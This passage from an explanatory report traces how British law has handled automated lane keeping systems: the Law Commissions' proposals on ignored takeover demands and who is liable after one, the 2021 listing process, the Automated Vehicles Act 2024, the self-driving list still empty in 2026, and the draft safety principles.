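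In July 2021 the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission replied that they could not set fixed rules for what happens when someone fails to respond to a demand to take over, because even a very capable system may have nowhere completely safe to stop. They wanted the authority approving each car to weigh the risk by looking at how often the car issues demands, how often people fail to respond and what happens when they do. A stop in lane might be tolerable if it were very rare, but in 2020 no approved cars were on British roads, so there was no record of how rare it would be.

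### Who is liable after an ignored demand?

Under the Commissions' proposals, the user-in-charge would regain a driver's liabilities when the minimum risk manoeuvre began, even if they had not touched the controls. Suppose a man is watching a film on his phone and misses the demand to take over. After 10 seconds the car starts to brake, and two seconds later a van runs into the back of it. He would legally be the driver at the time of the collision, even though software was braking the car.

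Ignoring the demand would not itself be an offence. If the car parked safely and legally at the side of the road, the user would have done nothing criminal. If it stopped in a motorway lane when it did not need to, the user would be guilty of unnecessary stopping, and perhaps of careless or dangerous driving. If somebody died, the user could be charged with causing death by dangerous driving. The usual exemptions for incapacity would protect a user who had a heart attack or stroke.

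The Commissions wanted the penalty to depend on the harm. Japan had a maximum fine of about £715 for failing to respond, which they thought far too low for someone whose car caused a pile-up. Under the 2019 model law drafted for American states by the Uniform Law Commission, the company behind the system instead remains responsible until a human takes over. The Uniform Law Commission reasoned that accepting the job of driving should be a deliberate choice, that fear for their own safety should be enough to make people respond, and that the company was best placed to make sure someone responded. A company could sound louder alarms, call the police or bar a repeat offender from using the system.

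British consultees were less sure about liability than about monitoring. Of the 80 who answered, 44 agreed with the Commissions' proposal, 11 disagreed and 25 gave another answer. Shoosmiths, a law firm, thought no other legal framework could work. Kennedys, another firm, accepted that a wilful or negligent failure to take over could be criminal, but thought it wrong to convict users for the car's fallback being worse than what a human driver would do. BLM Law proposed making the user liable only once they had taken over or the car had finished its manoeuvre.

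Many of the objections concerned the 10 seconds allowed for taking over. The CertiCAV team at Connected Places Catapult, a government-backed innovation centre, warned that this period might end before a distracted person had understood the situation that triggered the demand. Under the Commissions' proposal, that person could then be prosecuted for what the car did after the period ended.

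## What did the government decide, and what became of the list?

The Commissions wanted a separate national decision on whether a car approved under the ALKS Regulation counted as self-driving in British law. An approval authority, perhaps in another country, checks a car against a shared technical standard, but it does not decide whether the person in the driving seat should stop being responsible for how the car drives. With a separate decision, one manufacturer's ALKS might qualify as self-driving while another's remained driver assistance.

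The government agreed to look at each model separately, but the check it designed was so light that in practice it came close to automatic listing.

### The April 2021 decision

In April 2021 the Department for Transport announced that it expected cars with ALKS to count as automated vehicles under the 2018 Act. The Secretary of State would list each model only after it had whole vehicle type approval, which covers the complete car rather than one system. This left time to consider any evidence that had come to light since the ALKS itself was approved. The process had five steps:

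1. The manufacturer obtains approval under the ALKS Regulation, with evidence that the car can follow British road rules.
2. It submits the whole car for type approval in Great Britain or Northern Ireland.
3. The Vehicle Certification Agency, the UK's approval authority, checks that the ALKS approval is valid for British roads and informs the department.
4. If neither the agency nor the department knows of evidence that casts doubt on the car's ability to drive itself safely and lawfully, the Secretary of State lists the model.
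5. The manufacturer registers each car as automated with the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency. The owner has to insure it as automated, even if they never intend to use the system.

Officials could list a car if they were unaware of any evidence against it, and they did not have to look for any. A new model has little or no record on the road, so almost every approved car would have gone onto the list. The process did address one of the Commissions' complaints, that the authority approving a car might know nothing about British rules.

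Scrutiny would continue after the cars went on sale. The Secretary of State had to keep the list under review, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency would look into complaints, and the Vehicle Certification Agency planned to test various systems on British roads.

### What the government took from the Commissions

Many respondents had argued that a car which might stop in a motorway lane could not meet the criterion of avoiding positions where it would cause a collision. The department replied by citing the Commissions' third consultation paper, under which a car can drive itself even if a human has to take over in good time, but not if it hands back control with no warning.

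This was a fair use of half of the Commissions' argument. They had also set conditions for the alert and the time allowed, and a particular ALKS might fail them. The government's *Assessment of ALKS against the Monitoring & Control Tests* (2021) simply describes having to answer a transition demand as "compatible" with self-driving and the stop in lane as the "final option".

The department expected unanswered demands to be rare and to happen only when the driver was incapacitated. It gave no figures. A healthy person wearing headphones and watching a film on their phone could also miss a demand.

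It also took the view that a car stops driving itself when a transition demand times out, even though the software is still braking. The 2018 Act makes the insurer directly liable only while the car is driving itself, so a van driver hurt in a collision during the final stop might have to prove that somebody was at fault.

The department and the Commissions differed more sharply over the police car, the light collision and the overhead speed limit. The Commissions had doubted that every ALKS would handle all three. The department had raised the same worries in 2020 but now concluded that all three "must and can be met".

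"Must" is easy to defend, because the Regulation requires the system to obey the traffic rules of the country it is in. The department supported "can", which is a claim about engineering, with the responses and its conversations with stakeholders rather than with test results. It reasoned in its assessment that a car approved as complying with British road rules meets the criterion of complying with road rules. That conclusion depends on the quality of the approval, which the Commissions had found thin. The revised assessment still omits the Regulation's caveat that a system may not fully match a competent and careful driver in every situation.

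The department dropped its proposal to exempt drivers from prosecution if an ALKS made an unjustified stop on a motorway, although 41% of respondents agreed with it and 35% did not. It found that it could not exempt the driver without also exempting the car from the rule against such stops, which it wanted automated cars to obey. It accepted that prosecuting someone for a stop they had not controlled "would seem unfair", but said that moving responsibility elsewhere would take an Act of Parliament.

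### Films on the dashboard

Respondents opposed letting drivers do other things while ALKS was on, by 45% to 32%. The department attributed this to their doubts about ALKS. It thought that if a car could drive itself safely and lawfully, the driver might reasonably do something else, provided they could still respond to the car's requests.

The Highway Code gained a section on self-driving vehicles on 1 July 2022. Drivers may turn their attention from the road while a listed car is driving itself, and the Code tells them they are not responsible for how it drives. They must stay fit to drive and take over when the car prompts them. An amendment to the 1986 regulation on screens, which took effect the same day, allows films and other content on a listed car's built-in screen while the car is driving itself. The separate ban on hand-held phones still applies. Limiting the change to built-in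 screens fits the Commissions' condition that the screen should cut off when the car issues a transition demand.

The Code promised drivers more protection than the law provided, because it is only guidance and Parliament had not yet given anyone immunity from driving offences. A driver whose listed car missed a temporary speed limit could still have been liable for speeding, a strict liability offence, despite what the Code said.

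### The joint report of January 2022

The Commissions' final report recommended a new Act to settle this, with a "bright line" between driver assistance and self-driving. If a car has only driver assistance, the human is responsible for the driving, however much of it the car does. Once a car is authorised as self-driving and the system is on, the company behind it becomes responsible for the driving.

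A car would have to pass two stages to count as self-driving. It would first need technical approval, under either international rules or a domestic scheme. A British authority would then decide whether to authorise each of its features as self-driving. Approval under the ALKS Regulation would therefore get a car through only the first stage. The Commissions still accepted that a self-driving car may issue transition demands, on much the same conditions as before.

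The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission left ministers to decide how safe automated vehicles must be. They had consulted on three standards: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Respondents all wanted automated vehicles to be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about how much safer.

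### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Parliament passed the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* on 20 May 2024. Under section 1, a vehicle meets the self-driving test if its maker intends one of its features to let it travel autonomously, and it can do so "safely and legally". It travels autonomously if its equipment is in control and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving.

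That phrase helps ALKS, because someone who reads email until an alert sounds is not watching the road in order to intervene immediately. A car can therefore be self-driving even if the person in it must answer a transition demand. The word "legally" could make it harder for ALKS to qualify, because it requires an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. An ALKS that often missed overhead speed limits would fail even if it never hit anything.

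The Act also keeps the phrase "in at least some circumstances", which the car industry had relied on. The Secretary of State may authorise a car that passes the test in only some circumstances, so a system for motorway queues could still qualify. But each authorisation must specify the places and conditions in which the car passes, and the minister can suspend it after a single traffic infraction.

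Section 7 covers transition demands. If a car has to be able to issue them, the Secretary of State must set requirements designed to secure, as far as is reasonably practicable, that:

- anyone who might legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the demand, with particular regard to disabled users;
- they have long enough to prepare to take control and then to take it;
- the car goes on driving itself safely and legally in the meantime;
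- it gives a further alert when the time runs out;
- it deals safely with a user who has not taken over.

The Act does not set a number of seconds, so ten might be enough for one system and too few for another. Its requirement about disabled users could also be stricter than the ALKS Regulation, which allows the first four seconds to pass without a signal through touch. In 2021 the department said that the UK had negotiated for the later touch signal, and that the Regulation should therefore not discriminate against drivers with hearing loss.

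The rules on liability are more lenient towards users than the Commissions' 2020 proposals. Suppose a woman misses the car's demand to take over because she is watching a film on her phone, and the car brakes so badly that it causes a crash. She loses her immunity from driving offences when the transition period ends, but regains it if the offence results from the car breaching the requirement to deal safely with a user who has not taken over. This largely answers an objection from the law firm Kennedys, which did not want users convicted because of a car's poor fallback.

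A user who takes over is also not guilty of an offence that results from a problem the car created while it was driving, unless their own driving afterwards fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver. They would have to prove in court that they were the user-in-charge at the time and, in most cases, that the transition period had not ended, which would be very hard without the car's own records.

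The Act abolishes the 2018 list and replaces it with a public register of authorisations. It keeps the insurance scheme but simplifies the test for when the scheme applies. An authorised car is "driving itself" if it is travelling with an authorised feature engaged, and the authorisation specifies how the feature is engaged and disengaged. A court deciding a claim would no longer have to ask whether the car needed monitoring. The van driver in a collision during the final stop would have a direct claim if the feature still counted as engaged.

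### An empty list

None of this had replaced the 2018 list by the middle of 2026. The official text of the Act on 11 June 2026 still marked the provisions on authorisation, transition demands and the user's immunity as "prospective", meaning that they were not in force. A minister could therefore, in principle, still have added an ALKS car to the old list.

No minister had ever added a vehicle to the list. The government's page *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022) still showed no vehicles at the start of May 2026, and its history recorded no changes since it was published in April 2022. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), of the law firm DAC Beachcroft, confirmed on 19 June that the list was empty. When the government announced its decision in April 2021, it had said the first self-driving cars could be on the roads by the end of that year.

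Manufacturers had reasons to wait. The first version of the Regulation limited ALKS to 37 mph, users of a listed system would have had no immunity from prosecution, and from 2022 it was clear that a different authorisation system might replace the list.

The government has brought parts of the 2024 Act into force, but not the parts that ALKS needs. Most of Part 5, on permits for automated passenger services such as taxis and buses, took effect on 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, an online tracker of technology law. Simon Lightwood, a transport minister, told Parliament in December 2025 that full implementation of the Act, including the authorisation of self-driving vehicles, was on track for the second half of 2027. The minister still gave late 2027 as the date in a June 2026 letter to MPs, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary papers.

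### The draft safety principles

The Secretary of State cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament have approved a statement of safety principles. The government began consulting on a draft on 17 June 2026. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026), Lightwood said the final version would go to Parliament in 2027, subject to the outcome of the consultation.

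The draft sets the minimum standard as equivalent to that of careful and competent human drivers, the first of the Commissions' three options. The government had proposed much the same standard in 2022, when 56% of respondents supported it and 39% did not. Some wanted a higher standard because machines do not get tired or drunk. In the 2026 consultation, the government replied that "careful and competent" is already a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are distracted or drunk. It also feared that a British rule stricter than international ones would delay the cars.

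Some of the ten principles return to problems that the department had raised about ALKS in 2020. Self-driving vehicles should obey signs, speed limits and temporary restrictions, which covers the overhead limit. They should detect and respond safely to instructions from the emergency services, which covers the police car. They should recognise their own limits, and their design should take account of the country where they will drive. The principles do not specifically mention stopping after a light collision, though the duty to obey traffic law would cover this.

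Like the department's 2020 table, these principles mostly describe what a good car should do, without specifying how to establish that it does. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency and the Vehicle Certification Agency have made some progress on this by adapting the framework that driving examiners use into a set of skills for automated vehicles. The Dutch approval authority, RDW, is considering a similar approach for ALKS. It would define a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

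The government rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, because too few automated vehicles would be on British roads in the short to medium term to show whether they had met it. The consultation cites research by Waymo, an American operator of driverless taxis, which found 85% fewer serious injury crashes over 56.7 million miles. This is encouraging for Waymo's cars, but it is weak evidence about ALKS because Waymo's cars have nobody at the wheel to hand over to.

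The draft principles do not cover the handover to a human. The government left that to the rest of the regulatory framework, and its call for evidence on this closed in March 2026. It planned to consult again in the second half of the year, once it had drafted the framework, according to GreenFleet's *Call for evidence to shape self-driving vehicle framework*. British rules therefore still left open how long a distracted person needs to take over, the question that had most divided people over ALKS.

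### A faster ALKS and a different kind of hands-free car

The ALKS Regulation changed a good deal while the list stayed empty. In the 2020 call for evidence, the government had asked whether to allow ALKS at up to 70 mph. Respondents opposed this by 41% to 37%, and nine of the 12 insurers that replied were against it. Manufacturers liked the idea but wanted the UN to set the rules. The UN did so in amendments that took effect in January 2023, which raised the limit from 60 to 130 km/h (81 mph) and allowed lane changes.

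A car built to the new version could in principle meet the insurers' condition that it be able to change lanes to avoid an incident. A broader UN regulation on automated driving systems was due in early 2027, if countries adopted it. It would require manufacturers to present a structured safety case and report on how their systems perform in use.

Because no model has been listed, nobody in Britain can lawfully watch a film on the car's screen while ALKS drives in a motorway queue, which was the use under debate. Drivers got hands-free driver assistance instead. In April 2023 Ford launched BlueCruise in Britain on the Mustang Mach-E, an electric car, after the Department for Transport approved its use. It steers, accelerates and brakes at up to 80 mph on mapped stretches of motorway while the driver's hands are off the wheel. A camera checks that the driver is watching the road.

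BlueCruise could operate at more than twice the speed of the first ALKS, but it is Level 2 on SAE's scale and the human remains the driver. This is close to what the ABI and Thatcham had wanted for ALKS in 2020, an assistance system with an alert driver. It also depends on people supervising a system when they seldom have to intervene, and the Commissions' research suggested that people do this badly.

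A driver could easily mistake such a car for one that drives itself. To prevent this, the 2024 Act makes it an offence to market a car in a way likely to cause that confusion, and a separate offence to use certain protected terms for a car without authorisation.
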